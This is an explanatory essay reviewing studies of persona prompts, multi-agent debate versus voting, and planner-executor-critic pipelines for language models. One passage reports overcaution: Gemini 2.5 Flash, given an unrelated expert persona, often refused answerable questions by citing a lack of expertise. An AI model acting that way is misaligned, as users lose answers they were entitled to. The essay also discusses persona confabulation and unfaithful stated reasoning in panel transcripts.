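*Tree-of-Reasoning* (2025) does test the effect of removing roles from a medical system. Its outpatient doctor works with laboratory, radiology and pathology doctors. When the researchers removed a doctor, they passed that doctor's data to the outpatient doctor, so no information was lost. Performance improved with the number of doctors and was worst when a single model handled everything. This is better evidence for dividing the work than anything in the MAI-DxO paper. But each specialist reads a different part of the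 patient's record, whereas MAI-DxO's doctors all discuss the same findings. The researchers explain the result by saying that one model loses focus when it has to process every kind of data. The benefit may therefore come from the shorter and more uniform input, whatever the role is called.

### Testing the role prompt by itself

If calling a model an expert made it more accurate, the effect should appear when one model answers one question. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested this on six models, using 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, all multiple choice. Some prompts had no persona. Others described the model as a world-class expert in a field, a layperson, a young child or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered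 each question 25 times under each prompt.

No expert persona reliably improved accuracy on the science questions for any model. Matching the expert to the subject didn't help either. For example, a physics expert persona did no better on physics questions than no persona. Only the young child persona produced a significant gain, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. On the other question set, expert personas helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the engineering expert persona added 8.9 points. Basil and colleagues regard both results as quirks of a particular model, which seems right, since neither gain carried over even to the other Gemini model.

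Personas could also hurt performance. The layperson, child and toddler personas all made o4-mini worse at the science questions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the persona of an expert in an unrelated field, it often refused to answer, on average in 10.56 of 25 attempts per question. These refusals usually cited a lack of expertise. In a workflow with a lawyer persona, the role may likewise lead the model to withhold an answer it would have gotten right without a persona.

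The study tested single answers from models that are now old, so it can't rule out a benefit in longer tasks. It also fits the MAI-DxO results better than it first seems to, because Basil and colleagues advise developers to focus on task-specific instructions, and the descriptions of Microsoft's five doctors consist mostly of these. An instruction like "Keep three hypotheses and look for evidence against the first" tells a model what to do, unlike "You are a world-class physician."

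### Personas that have to agree

In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Educational Data Mining conference, 2026), Borchers, Shahrokhian and colleagues tested personas that discuss their answers. The task was qualitative coding, in which researchers label passages of text according to a codebook. The passages came from online mathematics tutoring, and the codebook had eight labels. Human coders had already labelled the passages, so the correct answers were known.

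The workflow copied how human coders work. Two personas first labelled a passage without seeing each other's choice. If they disagreed, they discussed it, and after repeated disagreement a third, neutral persona read both sides and decided. Each coder persona had a temperament, such as assertive or empathetic, and the two in a pair could have the same temperament or different ones. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. They tested six open models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and collected more than 77,000 coding decisions.

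Pairs with different personas took significantly longer to agree in four of the six models. In three of those four, a higher temperature weakened this effect. In all six, temperature affected whether and when the personas agreed. But neither using different personas nor changing the temperature reliably made the labels more accurate, and in most conditions a single model did as well as the group or better. Discussion reliably improved accuracy for only one model on one label, at low temperatures.

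Mixed personas argued for longer in these discussions, but the accuracy scores are not evidence that they examined the passage more thoroughly. Borchers and colleagues suggest that researchers can use the disagreements to find where the codebook is unclear. This requires saving the discussion.

### What the transcript of a panel shows

What the model wrote under each name in a saved discussion may differ from what that persona would have answered outside it, as an early experiment with GPT-3.5 found. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave groups of five personas different nationalities and asked them survey questions about international relations. Each persona answered privately before and after taking part in a group discussion.

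Some personas gave an opinion during the discussion that differed from their private answers before and after it, which Baltaji and colleagues call conformity. The persona that spoke first often changed its position before anyone else had spoken, apparently because the prompt listed the others' nationalities. In debates, 15.6 per cent of the final private answers matched neither the persona's first answer nor anything said in the discussion. In about 3 per cent of debate messages, a persona claimed a nationality other than its own. Both problems were more common when the personas were told to stand firm than when they were told to collaborate.

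A persona's private answer is only the output of another call to the same model with different input, and it varies too. Words like "conformity" and "peer pressure" are therefore misleading, because they suggest that the persona hides a real opinion from the group. When one persona disagreed with the other four at the start, it changed its private answer after the debate in 53 per cent of cases. Even when all five had agreed at the start, 29 per cent of the personas changed theirs, which disagreement in the group can't explain. The experiment does show that someone reading only the discussion would often be wrong about what the same persona answers when asked alone.

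The reasons in the medical panel's transcript may or may not be the ones that led to its decision. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Nori and colleagues credit Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with making the panel change course, but they base this on a reading of selected cases. They did not test whether the panel would have decided differently without those two roles' lines.

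The printed case doesn't show whether the simulated doctors influenced the choice of the main test. In both messages that order tests, a summary at the top names the "decisive test", and the comments by Dr. Test-Chooser, Dr. Challenger and Dr. Stewardship come below it. A language model writes from beginning to end, so if the message preserves the order of writing, those comments came too late to affect that choice, though they could have affected the additional tests listed further down. The model might also have simulated a discussion of the main test earlier, in reasoning that the transcript leaves out, since models like o3 work through a problem before they write their visible answer.

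The word "approved" in Dr. Stewardship's line needs the same caution, because the model that wrote it had also chosen the tests, and no one outside the model had checked the order. An investigator could test whether a role's line affects what follows by deleting it or replacing it with an objection, then rerunning the rest of the case. Separating the effect from chance would take many runs with and without the change.

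## Voting compared with discussion

A panel that discusses a case also produces several opinions, and counting them can improve accuracy even if no persona reads another's. An experiment therefore has to compare discussion with a plain vote to measure what discussion adds. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison with groups of five in *Debate or Vote* and found that the vote had higher average accuracy on both models in their main test.

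### Five answers, counted or discussed

The experiment compares a vote taken before discussion with one taken after it. In both cases, five copies of one model first answer a question independently. With voting alone, the program takes the most common of these answers. In debate, the paper's word for discussion, each copy then reads responses from the previous round, including its own, and answers again. After two, three or five rounds, the program takes the most common of the latest answers.

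The debates came in three forms. In decentralised debate, every copy reads all the other copies' responses. In sparse debate, each copy reads only some of them. In centralised debate, one copy reads the others' responses and writes the updated answer.

The main test used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of questions. These covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful or harmless. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven sets.

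| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Decentralised debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Decentralised debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse debate, five rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Centralised debate, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

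Centralised debate did worse than a single answer on both models, and Qwen's five-round debates also did worse than a single answer, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beats one.

With Qwen, the better method also depended on the task, which the average does not show. Voting scored 99 per cent on arithmetic, against 76 for two rounds of decentralised debate, and won by five points on school mathematics. On the other five sets, the same debate equalled or slightly beat voting. Its lead in formal logic is doubtful, because voting scored 54.0 per cent and the paper gives the debate's score as 55.6 in one table and 52.4 in another. With Llama, voting won on five of the seven sets.

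More capable models did not change this comparison much. With three copies of GPT-4, voting and debate scored within about 1.5 points of each other on four sets of questions.

Choi and colleagues also tested teams of personas on Qwen. For school mathematics, they combined a general assistant with a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. The vote scored 93.7 per cent and the best debate 89.0. For medicine, the team included a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, and debate scored 84.2 per cent to the vote's 82.4. The researchers suggest that personas suited to the task may help, but debate's lead was five of 272 questions, which is too few to establish a benefit.

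Some earlier studies found debate clearly better than voting, which may be partly due to how their programs extracted the answers. Choi and colleagues first extracted Qwen's answers with an earlier study's method, which could miss a correct answer in the text and mark it wrong. Debate scored 75.3 per cent on school mathematics and voting scored 67.0. When they told the model to put its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 and voting scored 94.0.

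### What a majority adds

Suppose five voters each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent. A majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$P=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k}=0.309+0.360+0.168=0.837$$

The vote raises accuracy from 70 to 83.7 per cent. Now suppose that in 60 per cent of cases all five voters give the same answer because they share a single draw, and that they are independent in the rest. In the shared cases the vote is no better than one voter, so the total is

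$$0.6\times 0.70+0.4\times 0.837=0.755.$$

The gain shrinks from 13.7 points to 5.5, although each voter is as accurate as before.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, express the same loss as an effective number of independent answers. For $N$ answers with correlation $\rho$ between each pair,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.6, so five answers carry about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. At the same correlation, a hundred answers would carry less information than 1.7 independent ones. The formula strictly applies to averages of numerical estimates, but it shows why adding personas soon stops helping.

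Qwen's results show how much the correlation depends on the task. The last column gives the result of applying the majority formula to the accuracy of a single answer.

| Questions | One answer | Vote of five | Majority of five independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| School mathematics | 87.1% | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 93.1% |
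| Professional medicine, personas | 78.9% | 82.4% | 93.3% |

The vote did better on arithmetic than the formula predicts. Wrong sums can be many different numbers, so two matching correct answers can win against three different wrong ones. If no two wrong answers matched, the expected score would be 99.5 per cent.

Voting barely helped in medicine because the five answers to a question mostly repeated the same mistakes. Accuracy was 79 per cent, and the results are much closer to those of a model that always gets the same 79 per cent of questions right than to those of one with a 79 per cent chance on every question.

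Personas of one model tend to share errors because they share what the model learned in training. A role prompt doesn't correct the model's errors about a drug or supply a fact that it never learned. Nguyen and colleagues list shared prompts and similar lines of reasoning as further causes. On medical questions, Qwen's vote with personas got eight more right than its vote without them. The personas may have made its errors slightly less alike, but a difference of that size could be chance.

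Choi and colleagues also prove that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of independent voters grows, if the right answer is the one a voter is most likely to give. The proof is of little use for groups of five, because with four options and a lead of ten percentage points for the right one, it gives no guarantee until there are more than 400 voters. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, voting lowers accuracy. Five independent voters choosing between two options, each right 40 per cent of the time, produce a correct majority only 32 per cent of the time.

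### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why debate adds so little. In a simplified version, a persona's belief is a bag of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The persona draws a ball at random, gives the answer that matches its colour and puts the ball back. Suppose five personas each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that each has a 60 per cent chance of being right.

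1. All five answer. On average, three are right and two are wrong.
2. Each persona reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching colour for each.
3. Each bag now holds ten balls, of which on average six are for the right answer. The expected chance of being right is still 60 per cent.

In a lucky round, four personas answer correctly and the chance rises to 70 per cent. In an unlucky one, only two do and it falls to 50. Weighted by their probabilities, the rises and falls cancel. In general, if the bag holds $S$ balls, the chance of a right answer is $p$ and the persona reads $n$ answers, then

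$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}]=\frac{pS+np}{S+n}=p.$$

Beliefs in this model form a martingale, meaning that their expected next value always equals their current value. They can drift a long way in a single debate, but on average they do not move towards the truth, however many rounds are held.

The theorem concerns the belief of one persona, whereas the user receives the result of a vote. In the example with the bags, a majority of the five personas is right 68.3 per cent of the time before any discussion. After one round it is right 66.7 per cent of the time, even though each persona is still right 60 per cent of the time. The vote becomes slightly less accurate because discussion changes all five bags in the same way, so an unlucky set of first answers affects every voter and makes their errors more alike.

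### Which assumptions carry the result

The most important assumption is that personas count answers and ignore reasons. In the model, a correct proof and a guess each add one ball. Real language models read each other's working and can sometimes find the mistake in it. If right answers come with more convincing reasons than wrong ones, the expected belief rises and the theorem no longer applies. The argument therefore leaves open that discussion can help, but shows that it needs something that favors correct answers, which exchanging opinions alone does not provide.

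The theorem also requires the answers a persona reads to be, on average, as reliable as its own. Identical personas that all read one another satisfy this condition. Choi and colleagues show that personas connected in a line or a ring may not satisfy it, although sparse debate behaved much the same in their tests.

Discussion between different personas can change their individual beliefs without improving the group's average accuracy. Suppose a doctor persona's bag has nine right balls out of ten, and a lawyer persona's has five. After one exchange, the doctor's expected chance of being right falls from 90 to 87 per cent and the lawyer's rises from 50 to 53, so the average stays at 70.

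As evidence for the theory, Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of individual copies barely changed over five rounds. But their figures begin after the first exchange, which sometimes changed accuracy itself. On arithmetic, a Qwen copy answering alone was right 81 per cent of the time, but the average fell to 54 per cent after one round of debate. Qwen's accuracy in formal logic also fell from 49 to 40 per cent between the first and fifth rounds. A more direct test gives the theory better support. The researchers reran the next round of a formal-logic debate five times from the same starting point, and the average accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of what it was before that round.

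In another experiment, the researchers fixed each copy's answer once it was correct. This raised the accuracy of five-round decentralised debate in formal logic from 50.0 to 68.3 per cent, so the copies often found the right answer and then abandoned it or were outvoted. No real workflow can use this method, because it requires the correct answer in advance. In a usable version, copies that agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answers. This raised the average accuracy of two-round debate from 73.3 to about 76.3 per cent, just below the 76.9 per cent for a vote without debate.

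### Confidence and diversity

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the martingale result for ordinary debate and add two features of human groups. One is confidence, which each copy states on a scale from 0 to 10. The other copies give more weight to confident answers. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

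If a bag holds three right balls and two wrong ones, a typical round might produce three right answers and two wrong ones. When each right answer adds 0.8 of a ball and each wrong answer adds 0.4, the share of right balls rises from 3 out of 5 (60 per cent) to 5.4 out of 8.2 (66 per cent). With equal weights, the share would stay at 60 per cent.

The other addition increases the diversity of the starting answers. The program collects ten answers instead of five and starts the debate with the five that differ most. With Qwen, the share of debates that began with at least one correct answer rose from 79 to 91 per cent. This improves the starting position, but the debate is still a martingale because the copies update their beliefs in the same way. Compared with a vote, the diversity step on its own improved Qwen's accuracy on six of eight test sets but lowered it on the broadest, MMLU, from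 76.4 to 74.3 per cent.

With both additions, debate beat the vote by about 2.5 points on average for each of the two models. The method requires more than a change of prompt, because Zhu and colleagues had to train the models to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. They compared the trained debate with an ordinary vote of untrained copies. Comparing it with a vote weighted by the trained copies' confidence, without discussion, would show whether the discussion itself helped.

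Nguyen and colleagues instead change the input to each copy. Their program gives each copy the uncertainty of the other answers and the result of the last vote, and a filter passes on only the replies that differ most from one another and from the majority. On average, this method beat voting by one to six points for all four small models they tested. Ordinary debate beat voting for two of the four, including Llama 3.1 8B. Choi and colleagues had found that voting did better for that model on a similar set of tasks, so small leads in either direction may depend on the set-up.

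### Debate and voting under the same limit

Debate usually generates more text than voting, which could by itself improve the answer. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) therefore limited each method to 960 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question. The debate had two debaters and a moderator who gave the verdict. The questions came from GSM8K and MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

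| Questions and model | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

In Hu and colleagues' figures, voting averages 61.8 per cent and debate 57.7, although they write that debate slightly beats voting on average. Debate won two of the four comparisons. In the first, Ministral on GSM8K, the vote scored far below the model's single answer, probably because the random sampling used for the votes caused arithmetic errors, so the result is hard to interpret. In the second, Llama on MuSiQue, debate corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers but changed 37 of its right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of ten questions out of 300. This comparison was not fair either, since the debates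 used most of their allowance and the votes often used very little.

When Llama's three votes on MuSiQue all differed, voting was right 16 per cent of the time and debate 35 per cent. Few of the voted answers in these cases were correct, so debate rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A program that votes first and starts a debate only when all three votes differ beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, although chance could explain gains of this size.

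Such a program can't detect errors that the voters share. When Llama's three votes agreed, they were right only 52 per cent of the time. In 31 of the 47 cases that debate corrected, at least two votes had agreed on a wrong answer, so the program would not have started a debate. Before treating agreement as a sign of reliability, a designer should check how often unanimous answers are wrong.

### Voting, consensus and the number of rounds

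In *Voting or Consensus* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three expert personas discuss every question, and the researchers vary whether the discussion ends in a vote or a consensus. Because the personas talk for three rounds before they vote, a better result for voting in this study does not show that voting works better than discussion.

"Voting or Consensus? Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Debate" recommends consensus for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning questions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher than voting on three knowledge tests, while voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher than consensus on three reasoning tests. Kaesberg's thesis adds a seventh test, of difficult mathematics, and repeats the comparison with a 70-billion-parameter model.

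| Test | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (unstated steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
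| Difficult mathematics | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 |

The recommendation to use voting for reasoning rests on two tests, the murder mysteries and a reading test. On the murder mysteries, voting led by 26 points with the smaller model, but the lead disappeared with the larger one. Kaesberg warns that the smaller model had trouble following the instructions under the consensus rules, so the lead probably reflects formatting failures. In mathematics, which surely requires reasoning, consensus was well ahead with the larger model. Only the reading test shows a large and stable advantage for voting, though consensus did better on questions that the passage does not answer.

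Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the size of the group and the length of the discussion, using StrategyQA and a simple vote. Accuracy tended to rise as the number of personas increased from one to ten, and to fall as the number of rounds increased over the same range. They advise adding personas rather than rounds. The results are noisy, with a sudden improvement at ten rounds, and come from a single test. But Choi and colleagues also found lower average scores in longer decentralised debates.

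Conformity may be one reason why longer discussions don't help. The personas often improved the first speaker's draft instead of proposing an answer from their own field. When all three had to write a draft before reading anything, average accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 58.3 to 62.8 per cent. In approval voting, the personas endorsed so many answers that 59 per cent of the votes on MMLU never produced a winner, which is another sign of conformity.

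In another test, the researchers showed a persona the group's final answer and asked whether to change it. The persona objected less often when it could also read the discussion, and on StrategyQA the rate of objections fell by 60 per cent. The persona may have been conforming, or the discussion may have contained good reasons for the answer. The objections did not improve the results.

### When the personas know different things

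In all these experiments, every persona receives the same question and facts, but the case for discussion is strongest when each member of a group knows something the others don't.

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example must choose between offering its data for download and letting researchers use them only on a secure site. All three advisers know the same three points in favour of the download and the same one in favour of the secure site. Each also knows a different second point in favour of the secure site. If they vote without discussion, all three choose the download, because each knows three points for it and only two for the secure site. Together, however, they know four points for the secure site, so if all the points matter equally, they should choose that instead.

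Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and have used such tasks since the 1980s to study how groups pool what they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) turns the idea into a test for language models. As a rough guide, models should solve a good task at least 80 per cent of the time when they have all the facts, and at most 20 per cent when each has only its own share and has not yet talked to the others. Any large improvement after discussion must then come from pooling facts.

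People often fail to pool facts that are divided among them. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes how groups get in their own way by spending more time on facts everybody already knows, and how members mostly mention facts that support the option they preferred at the start. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups were significantly less likely to reach the right answer when the facts were divided than when everyone had all of them. It also cites a benchmark of 65 such tasks as evidence that groups of language models reproduce many of these failures. In the hospital's case, the advisers could discuss the download's well-known advantages for three rounds and never mention the points that should decide the matter.

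A group may also fail to follow its best-informed member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) states this concern about language models in its title, and cites psychological research from 1995 on the importance of "knowing who knows what". The debate prompt that Choi and colleagues print does not give a model this information, because it introduces each reply only as "One of the agents' response", with no name or role. If the persona teams used the same prompt, the lawyer persona could not tell whether a medical opinion came from the doctor or the programmer. Adding the role to each reply would be easy, but it would help only if the doctor persona knew more than the others, for example because it alone had the patient's file.

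### Tracing a vote and a discussion

After a vote without discussion, an investigator can calculate exactly how much each persona affected the result. If three of five personas voted to publish, switching any one of those three votes to the other option would have reversed the result without changing the other personas' answers. The vote count leaves out the reasons, but if the program saves the full responses, the investigator can read the reasons each persona gave before seeing the others' responses.

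A discussion records more of the reasons than a vote does, including objections and replies. But later answers depend on earlier ones, so the investigator can't determine one persona's effect just by removing its answer from the result. In Hu and colleagues' debates with Llama on MuSiQue, at least one debater changed position in two thirds of cases. As with the medical panel, only repeated reruns could show which message caused such a change.

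Developers can keep some of the advantages of both voting and discussion by having the personas answer separately, saving those answers and the vote, and then holding a discussion and a second vote. Comparing the two votes shows whether the discussion reversed the result and which personas switched. If a filter decides what the personas read, the program should save its choices too. Nguyen and colleagues' filter makes this easy because it outputs only the numbers of the messages to keep, and the program passes those messages on word for word.

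## A planner, an executor and a critic in sequence

In a sequential hand-off, every persona after the first starts from another persona's answer, rather than from scratch as in voting without discussion. It may correct that answer or introduce an error. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, counted how often each happened in a sequence of three personas. Barrak attributes an accuracy increase of up to 36 percentage points to an "accountable" hand-off between them, but the paper's figures suggest that most of that increase was present before the first hand-off.

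### Three roles and eight line-ups

The questions are all multiple choice: 127 on programming (PythonIO), 283 on logic (LogiQA) and 263 from standardised exams such as the SAT (AGIEval). A planner reads the question and proposes an answer. An executor reads the question and the planner's answer, then gives its own. A critic reads the question and both answers and gives the final one. Because the planner's "plan" is a first attempt at the answer, the experiment tests how well models review an answer more than how well they divide up a task.

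Barrak gave these roles to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The study tested eight of the 27 possible line-ups: three with one model in every role and five with a mix of models. Each line-up ran in two versions. In the simple pipeline, every stage receives the question and the current answer and returns a single letter. In the accountable pipeline, the program checks each output, passes it on in a fixed format and records every stage's answer.

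### Repair, harm and blame

A stage repairs an answer by changing it from wrong to right and harms it by doing the reverse. Barrak's algorithm compares all three stages' answers with the correct one and, if the final answer is wrong, attributes the error to one stage.

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Repair or harm | Blamed stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | None | None |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Executor harms, critic repairs | None |
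| Wrong | Right | Right | Executor repairs | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Critic repairs | None |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Critic harms | Critic |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Executor repairs, critic harms | Critic |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor harms | Executor |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | Planner |

When all three stages are wrong, the algorithm attributes the error only to the planner, although the executor and the critic each had a chance to correct the answer. Those two may have made different errors from the planner's, as when the correct answer is C and the three stages choose A, B and D. The algorithm also needs the correct answer, which someone using a pipeline for real work usually doesn't have.

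Repair and harm rates together determine whether a reviewing stage is worth adding. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right when they reach the stage, $r$ the share of wrong answers it repairs and $h$ the share of right answers it harms. The share that is right afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)\,r,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$a < \frac{r}{r+h}.$$

A critic that corrects 40 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 10 per cent of right ones improves accuracy only if fewer than 80 per cent of the first answers are right. It raises an accuracy of 60 per cent to 70 per cent, but lowers an accuracy of 90 per cent to 85 per cent because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

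### What the accountable version changed

The largest gains came on the programming questions.

| Planner, executor, critic | Simple | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 61.4% | 97.6% |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | 63.8% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 73.2% | 89.0% |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 71.7% | 99.2% |
| Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o | 71.7% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 99.2% | 99.2% |
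| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 99.2% | 99.2% |

On the logic questions, no line-up gained more than four points. On the exam questions, the all-GPT-4o line-up rose from 57.4 to 77.2 per cent, but the Claude, GPT-4o, Claude line-up fell by 2.3 points. Across the three benchmarks, accuracy rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in five, mostly by less than a point.

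Barrak estimates that accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model. Median response times rose from about two seconds in the lightest settings to between 20 and 25 seconds in the heavier ones. The strongest model, Gemini, improved very little, with three calls in sequence answering five more of the 673 questions correctly than a single call. Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic, but that combination matched Gemini alone on two benchmarks and got two fewer questions right on the third.

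### Where the gain came from

The planner reads only the question, so if the hand-off caused the improvement, the planner should be about as accurate as the same model working alone. The table shows the planner's accuracy averaged over all the accountable pipelines in which that model was the planner.

| Benchmark | Model | Alone | As planner | In all three roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PythonIO | Claude | 53.5% | 96.1% | 97.6% |
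| PythonIO | GPT-4o | 69.3% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| PythonIO | Gemini | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| AGIEval | Claude | 58.2% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| AGIEval | GPT-4o | 43.7% | 59.5% | 77.2% |
| AGIEval | Gemini | 92.4% | 92.6% | 93.5% |
| LogiQA | Claude | 79.5% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| LogiQA | GPT-4o | 67.5% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| LogiQA | Gemini | 84.5% | 84.8% | 85.2% |

On PythonIO, Claude was wrong 46.5 per cent of the time when working alone and 3.9 per cent of the time as planner. Hand-offs can't explain that difference, because the planner answers before any take place. The executor and critic then added only about two correct answers out of 127. GPT-4o shows the same pattern on PythonIO, where the later stages added no correct answers.

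Different prompts or answer formats are a more likely cause. GPT-4o working alone cost a median of $0.0009 per PythonIO question, which at the study's prices pays for at most 45 tokens of output, so it must have answered with hardly any written working. If the planner's prompt led it to reason first, that could explain its gain. Claude's cost when working alone would cover up to 360 tokens, so its low score may have another cause, such as answers that the program failed to read, as happened in Choi and colleagues' experiment. Running each model alone with the planner's prompt and format would show whether these differences explain the results.

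The later stages clearly helped in one case in the table. On AGIEval, GPT-4o answered 59.5 per cent of questions correctly as planner, and the all-GPT-4o pipeline answered 77.2 per cent correctly. This is consistent with the break-even formula, since a model with a low starting accuracy leaves many errors to repair. But two further attempts at a question can help even without review, and Barrak didn't compare the pipeline with a vote of three separate answers.

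The accountable version also seems to have kept the critic from spoiling right answers. In the simple PythonIO pipelines, the score depended mostly on which model came last. Gemini was almost always right on these questions, but when its answers went to a GPT-4o critic, the pipeline scored 71.7 per cent, close to GPT-4o's score alone. The critic apparently changed about 35 right answers to wrong ones. In the accountable version, it left nearly all of them unchanged. This is the study's best evidence for the new hand-off, which also let the critic see both earlier answers instead of only the latest. However, a change in the critic's instructions could have had the same effect.

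Barrak's claim that unstructured pipelines reduce accuracy also needs qualifying. When one model filled all three roles, even the simple pipeline scored higher than that model alone in six of nine comparisons. It scored lower in two, both with Gemini.

### Whose errors, and how many arrive

The study concludes that most failures the pipeline couldn't correct began with the planner. The blame rule favours this conclusion, since it counts every case in which all three stages are wrong as the planner's failure. The two line-ups with GPT-4o as planner gave 213 wrong first answers on AGIEval but only 84 wrong final answers, so the later stages corrected at least 129 of the planner's errors. Another check is to reverse the order of the mixed team, which scored 90.9 per cent on AGIEval with GPT-4o first and Gemini last, and 92.4 with Gemini first and GPT-4o last. The scores differed by four questions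 on AGIEval, none on PythonIO and nine on LogiQA.

Barrak's repair rates are also easy to misread. Barrak describes them as aggregated over all experiments, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases only when calculated from the number of cases in AGIEval. The rates are also shares of all cases, including those that needed no repair, so a model that works behind a weak planner has more chances to repair errors. The last column below divides the same repairs by an estimate of the wrong answers each executor received, assuming that each planner erred equally often in all of its line-ups.

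| Executor | Repairs, as a share of all cases | Repairs, as a share of wrong answers received |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.0% | about 49% |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | about 8% |
| Gemini | 1.3% | about 14% |

Claude still comes first, but GPT-4o and Gemini swap places. The corrected rates are still not a fair ranking, because the models received errors of different difficulty. Gemini mostly received mistakes made by Claude or by Gemini itself, which were probably harder to spot than those made by GPT-4o.

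Among the critics, GPT-4o has the highest published repair rate, at 5.2 per cent. On the same assumption about planners, roughly 35 of its 41 repairs came from the all-GPT-4o line-up, where it had many errors to work on. These repairs are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o would make a good critic for Gemini, the role Barrak recommends for it.

### Newer comparisons with a single agent

Barrak's single models each gave one answer, but a single agent can also use tools, check its work and try again. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent workflows with such an agent. They rebuilt all six from published designs on a common platform, using GPT-4.1 throughout. They ran each three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks in mathematics, reading, coding and other subjects, and once on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web searches, files and other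 tools.

| Workflow | Arrangement | Ten benchmarks | Tokens per task | GAIA | Tokens per GAIA task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One controller with tools | 76.7% | 23,700 | 37.6% | 460,000 |
| AutoGen | A writer and a critic alternate | 67.9% | 11,600 | 35.8% | 383,000 |
| Jarvis | A controller plans, executors work, the controller combines | 69.3% | 8,700 | 46.7% | 332,000 |
| CAMEL | An instructor and an assistant alternate | 68.6% | 7,700 | 39.4% | 469,000 |
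| ChatEval | Three experts speak in turn, twice | 74.9% | 103,000 | 38.2% | 1,887,000 |
| LLM-Debate | Two agents debate, a third step combines | 74.7% | 33,000 | 37.0% | 415,000 |
| EvoAgent | Agents with varied prompts, answers combined | 79.7% | 30,000 | 36.4% | 1,574,000 |

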